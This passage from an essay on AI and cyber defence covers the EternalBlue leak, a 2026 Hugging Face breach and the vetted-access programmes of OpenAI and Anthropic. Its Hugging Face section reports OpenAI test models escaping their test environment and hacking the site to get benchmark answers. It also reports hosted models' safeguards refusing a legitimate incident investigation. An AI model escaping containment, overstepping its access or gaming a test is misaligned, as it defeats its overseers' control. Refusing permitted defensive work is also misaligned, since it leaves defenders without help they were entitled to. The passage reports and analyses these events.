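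Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike were also easier to find than a privately run AI model. The program has to communicate with the machines it controls, so researchers can scan the internet for the servers it uses. A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't need a server that researchers could find this way. The campaign is a better guide to what companies could achieve against stolen accounts and exposed models, which they can repeatedly find and shut down.

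### The EternalBlue leak

EternalBlue shows what can happen when a withheld capability becomes available to everyone. It was a Microsoft Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had kept secret and reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

WannaCry, a worm (a program that spreads between computers by itself), struck on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments attribute it to North Korea. On 27 June another worm, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence, and a White House estimate put the damage at more than $10 billion.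 The patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck and 105 days when NotPetya did.

Skilled attackers could have used the patch to start writing their own exploit in March, but the large outbreaks came only after someone had published a finished one. Even a state with capable hackers apparently benefited from not having to write the exploit itself, which was the hard part.

The leak did not give its users the other skills an attack needs. WannaCry's operators had solved the breaking-in and spreading parts of the earlier five-stage example, but they collected only about $140,000 in ransom. A researcher halted the first version within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked.

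The NSA's secrecy also kept Microsoft from repairing the flaw. Secrecy still worked against most attackers before the leak, but it did not keep related tools from a strong state. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese espionage group had been using versions of other NSA hacking tools since March 2016, a year before the leak.

EternalBlue was a finished weapon that worked at once on unpatched machines. A frontier model has to find or build such a weapon first, and defenders can use the same model to repair flaws. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so EternalBlue did not cause all the damage. Most leaked exploits cause nothing comparable, so these two disasters are weak evidence of how likely the next one is. The closest parallel in AI is the cryptographic research that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret.

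### The break-in at Hugging Face

Defenders also lose tools when companies restrict what their models will do. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, stole login details and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first gave the records to commercially hosted frontier models. The records contained real attack commands, and the requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

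Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which kept the stolen login details inside the company. The model helped them do in hours what would usually take days. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) stresses that they had tried American models first. The company did not name those models, but Maschmeyer's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (Irregular Warfare Initiative) and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* both identify them as Anthropic's, including Fable.

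Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking ability, with refusals reduced and the usual safeguards switched off. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

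Limits on customers could not have prevented an attack that began inside a frontier company. OpenAI's production safeguards might have, since its technical report concludes that they would have detected the activity as unsafe. But the same kind of filter also hindered the investigation of the attack.

People quickly used the incident to argue against restriction. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, who sees no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let defenders work without asking anyone's permission. His business depends on open models, but the company took a more moderate position in its disclosure. It said the case is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted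 models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

Sacks is right about reading attack records. GLM-5.2 could do it well enough, so blocking that work hindered defenders but did little to stop attackers, who could download the same model. Blocking requests for new exploits may hinder attackers more, because open-weight models were still much worse at writing them in July 2026.

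Hugging Face was also better placed than most victims. It had the hardware and staff to run a large model, and GLM-5.2 had come out only a month earlier. A small hospital in the same situation might have had to respond without a model.

### Vetted access in practice

AI companies propose to solve this problem with vetted access. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can examine software without its source code. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work and gave American and British government testers access to the model to evaluate it. Hugging Face joined the programme only after the July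 attack.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules for its three tiers.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
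| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Analysing an attack like the one on Hugging Face falls under the lowest tier. Although two days is quick for an application, it is too slow during an attack, so a company has to apply beforehand. AppSec Santa (2026), one researcher's newsletter, describes a faster case, with a block in the morning and approval that afternoon. But Anthropic warns that approved users may still get refusals for permitted work. In an earlier version of its rules, Anthropic also said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

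Stricter checks would wrongly reject more defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 are attackers. A review that stops 95% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of defenders admits five attackers and turns away 495 defenders. A stricter review that stops 99% of attackers but wrongly rejects 20% of defenders admits one attacker and turns away 1,980 defenders. The stricter review makes sense for writing exploits if open models do that badly, but not for reading attack records, which open models do well. Anthropic roughly follows this logic by requiring more evidence in its tiers for more dangerous work.

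Anthropic also tries to make approved accounts harder to steal or resell. At least every seven days, members of the lowest tier must replace the keys that connect their software to the model, and from 15 December 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These rules mean a stolen login works for less time, so it costs more per day of use. They are less effective against someone who passes the checks under their own name and then sells access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in its programme descriptions how many approved accounts end up with attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether ReliaQuest's seller is an exception or part of a large trade.

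Some legitimate defenders will not qualify for access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The American government takes part in reviews for the highest tier, though existing Glasswing members joined that tier without a new review. A power company in a country that Washington distrusts may therefore have to rely on open-weight models.

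Security firms can reach some of the defenders who would never apply for access themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike that use its models on their customers' behalf. Anthropic allows similar services after a separate application. These services protect many organisations without giving each one access to the model, though a small hospital still has to pay the security firm.

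The best evidence that vetted access helps defenders is still Mosk's finding that firms in Project Glasswing disclosed and repaired many more flaws. That finding covers large technology companies with their own security teams. There is no comparable evidence that hospitals, schools or water plants repair their systems or recover from attacks faster once they or their security firms have access.
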